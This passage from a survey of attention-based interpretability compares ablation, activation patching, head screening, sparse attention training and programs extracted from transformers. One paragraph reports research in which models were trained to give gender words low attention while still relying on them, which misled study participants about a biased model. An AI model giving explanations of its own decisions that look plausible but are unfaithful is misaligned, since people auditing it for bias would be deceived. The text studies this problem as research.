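|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
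| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights evidently mark words that help predict the label, while the adversary's usually do not. This is evidence about which words are useful for the task, but it does not show that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, as a faithful explanation would require.

Searching for substitute attention weights tests whether the learned pattern is unique, so it does not settle whether the model relies on the tokens it attends to most. For example, the one-layer classifiers of Varre and colleagues relied on the tokens they attended to most, even though other attention weights would have worked equally well.

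In 2020, Pruthi and co-authors showed that training can make attention misleading. They penalised attention to words that helped the model with its task, such as words that reveal gender. The models learned to give these words little weight but continued to rely on them, with little loss of accuracy. In a study with human participants, the altered patterns led people to believe that a biased model did not use gender. Pruthi and co-authors were concerned that plausible but unfaithful explanations can harm people affected by a model's decisions. A model can rely on a word despite giving it a small weight if the word has a large value, or if the model reads the word's information from another position.

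Substitute patterns are easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training did not produce different patterns for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For transformers, Brunner and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues worked out when a head's output determines its attention weights, but these results also concern whether a pattern is unique. To find out whether a model depends on a pattern, researchers have to change the model or its input.

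### Tests that turn a pattern into evidence

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output, usually with zero or its average over many inputs, and measuring how performance changes. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on short stories, some of which mention a secret code word and later ask for it. In one training run, four heads in the first layer gave the code word between 14% and 27% of their attention when the model had to repeat it. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer left it at 85%. Removing just one of the four never lowered accuracy below about 60%, so ablating heads one at a time would have understated their importance.

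These heads gave most of their attention to other positions, and ablation cannot show which part of the pattern mattered. A more direct test is to replace a head's attention weights with those the rule prescribes, leave its value matrix unchanged, and check whether the model still gives the same answers. If it does, the rule is an adequate substitute for the pattern, though there may be others, as the success of uniform attention on bracket languages suggests.

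Activation patching tests what information a head carries. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name they mention. The researcher then copies a single head's output from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, any change must come from the information that differs between them.

Comparing random seeds can show whether a finding is typical of the task or specific to one run. Chance partly determines which head learns which rule, so the comparison should be between rules, not head positions. Xu trained the code-word model from six seeds and identified a different set of heads in each. In the second run, removing the four identified heads, all in the last two layers, lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the first-layer heads that had mattered in the first run lowered it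 to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use those first-layer heads. But the control for the second run removed heads only from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have had the same effect.

One can also choose inputs on which rival rules select different positions, as Urrutia and colleagues do when they swap tokens to tell a positional rule from a content rule. Another test of this kind, on Xu's model, used a longer gap before the question and put distracting tokens in between. In the first run, the model answered 94% of these questions correctly after 800 training steps, but only 22% after 4,000. On the usual gaps, its accuracy was 98% and then 84%. The rule "attend to the code word, wherever it is" predicts success on both kinds of input, so by step 4,000 it described the whole model only on inputs like those in training.

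### Screening heads by their attention patterns

Xu combines several of these tests into a method for finding the heads behind an ability. The first step ranks heads by how much their output varies across inputs. In the first run of the code-word model, the outputs of the four important heads went from pointing in about two directions to about 22 as the model learned the task. The second step screens heads for a specific pattern, such as attention to the token after an earlier match. It uses a measure called selectivity, the ratio of a head's attention at the target position to its attention at a typical other position. The third step removes the selected heads and compares the result with removing random heads from the same layers.

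The usual threshold for an induction head is a selectivity of 50. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a head can reach this threshold with less than 0.2 of its attention on the target, so a head that passes may still attend mostly to other tokens.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu applied the second and third steps to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had described name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name, and S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and suppress it. Xu screened for these patterns in Pythia 1B and two other models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which use about the same number of parameters for each token. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost when Xu removed the selected heads:

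| Model | Original accuracy | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-Inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The name-mover heads in Pythia show that an attention pattern can fit a rule without having the expected effect. The most selective head attended 20 times as much to the correct name as to the other name. Yet removing the five most selective heads raised accuracy slightly, and the change was within the range that removing random heads produced.

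The name movers still contribute. When Xu removed them together with the S-Inhibition heads, accuracy fell to 37.6%, about 20 points lower than when only the S-Inhibition heads were removed, and the model preferred the wrong name on average. How much the name movers matter therefore depends on which other heads are present.

A head's apparent importance also depends on the measure used. In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition heads barely affected accuracy, but the correct name's average lead over the wrong one in output score fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

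Random-removal controls also need to be repeated. In OLMo, the first random set that Xu removed as a control for the S-Inhibition heads raised accuracy by 5 points. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The effect of removing the S-Inhibition heads still stands out from this average. Removing the name movers lowered accuracy by 17 points, but this is within one standard deviation of the average loss in their own random control, which was 9.6 points.

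Xu interprets the table as evidence that different models solve the same task with different kinds of heads. But with only one training run per model, the differences could come from the random seed as well as from the architecture or the training data.

### Training attention to be readable

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to interpret. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every connection between a querying position i and an attended position j in a trained language model, then continue training it. The gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function. An open gate leaves the softmax weight unchanged, and a closed gate sets it to 0. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss at or below a target. Whenever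 the loss is below the target, training puts more emphasis on closing gates.

After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. In GPT-2, this is far less than one connection per querying position, so a head usually passes on no information.

Performance dropped slightly. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B, which raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 2% and 4% respectively. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Training used short sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B.

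Draye and colleagues used activation patching to count how many heads the sparse and original versions of each model needed to account for 90% of their preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

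The smaller circuits still need interpretation. Draye and colleagues identify the nine heads as induction heads because each token attends to one earlier position at a fixed distance. But the second copy of the string repeats the first in the same order, so "attend to the token that followed the earlier match" and "attend a fixed number of places back" select the same position. A prompt with letters inserted into only one of the copies would distinguish the two rules.

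A position with a closed gate can still affect a head's output. The gate blocks the position's value vector, but the model applies gates after softmax, so the position's logit can still reduce the weights of positions whose gates are open. The circuits describe the sparse model, and the additional training may have changed how the model copies strings, so the circuits do not show how the original model copies them.

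In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design a model, the Discrete Transformer, that they can translate into a program. Each position carries a list of separate numbers instead of one long vector, and each head copies a single number from one position to another. Small networks, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic. Training starts with soft choices and gradually lowers a temperature until every choice is nearly one-hot.

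To extract the program, the researchers use validation data to test whether each head attends a fixed number of places back or to the largest or smallest number within a window. They then search for a formula that reproduces each small network and combine the results into Python code. Running this code in place of the model tests the whole computation, including the attention rules.

The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, such as adding the last two numbers or computing parity. They scored 0.98 and 0.99 on two more tasks. They failed on the other two, scoring 0.67 on a division task and 0.02 on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field.

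The programs also show that an attention pattern alone doesn't reveal how much a head contributes to the output. In the program for adding the last two numbers, two heads attend to the previous position and copy the same number. The output multiplies one copy by 1.00 and the other by 0.01, so one head contributes 100 times as much as the other even though their patterns are identical.

In a second example, the model computes the larger of the last two numbers. It normally uses attention to copy the previous number and one of its small networks to compare the two. When Zhang and colleagues removed those networks, the attention learned to select the larger number directly. The model still computed the same function, but its attention selected by content instead of position.

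Readability limits what the Discrete Transformer can compute. Each head copies one number, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. The main comparison is with MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, so this comparison does not measure how much accuracy the design loses relative to an ordinary transformer. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models on short algorithmic tasks and left larger models to future work.
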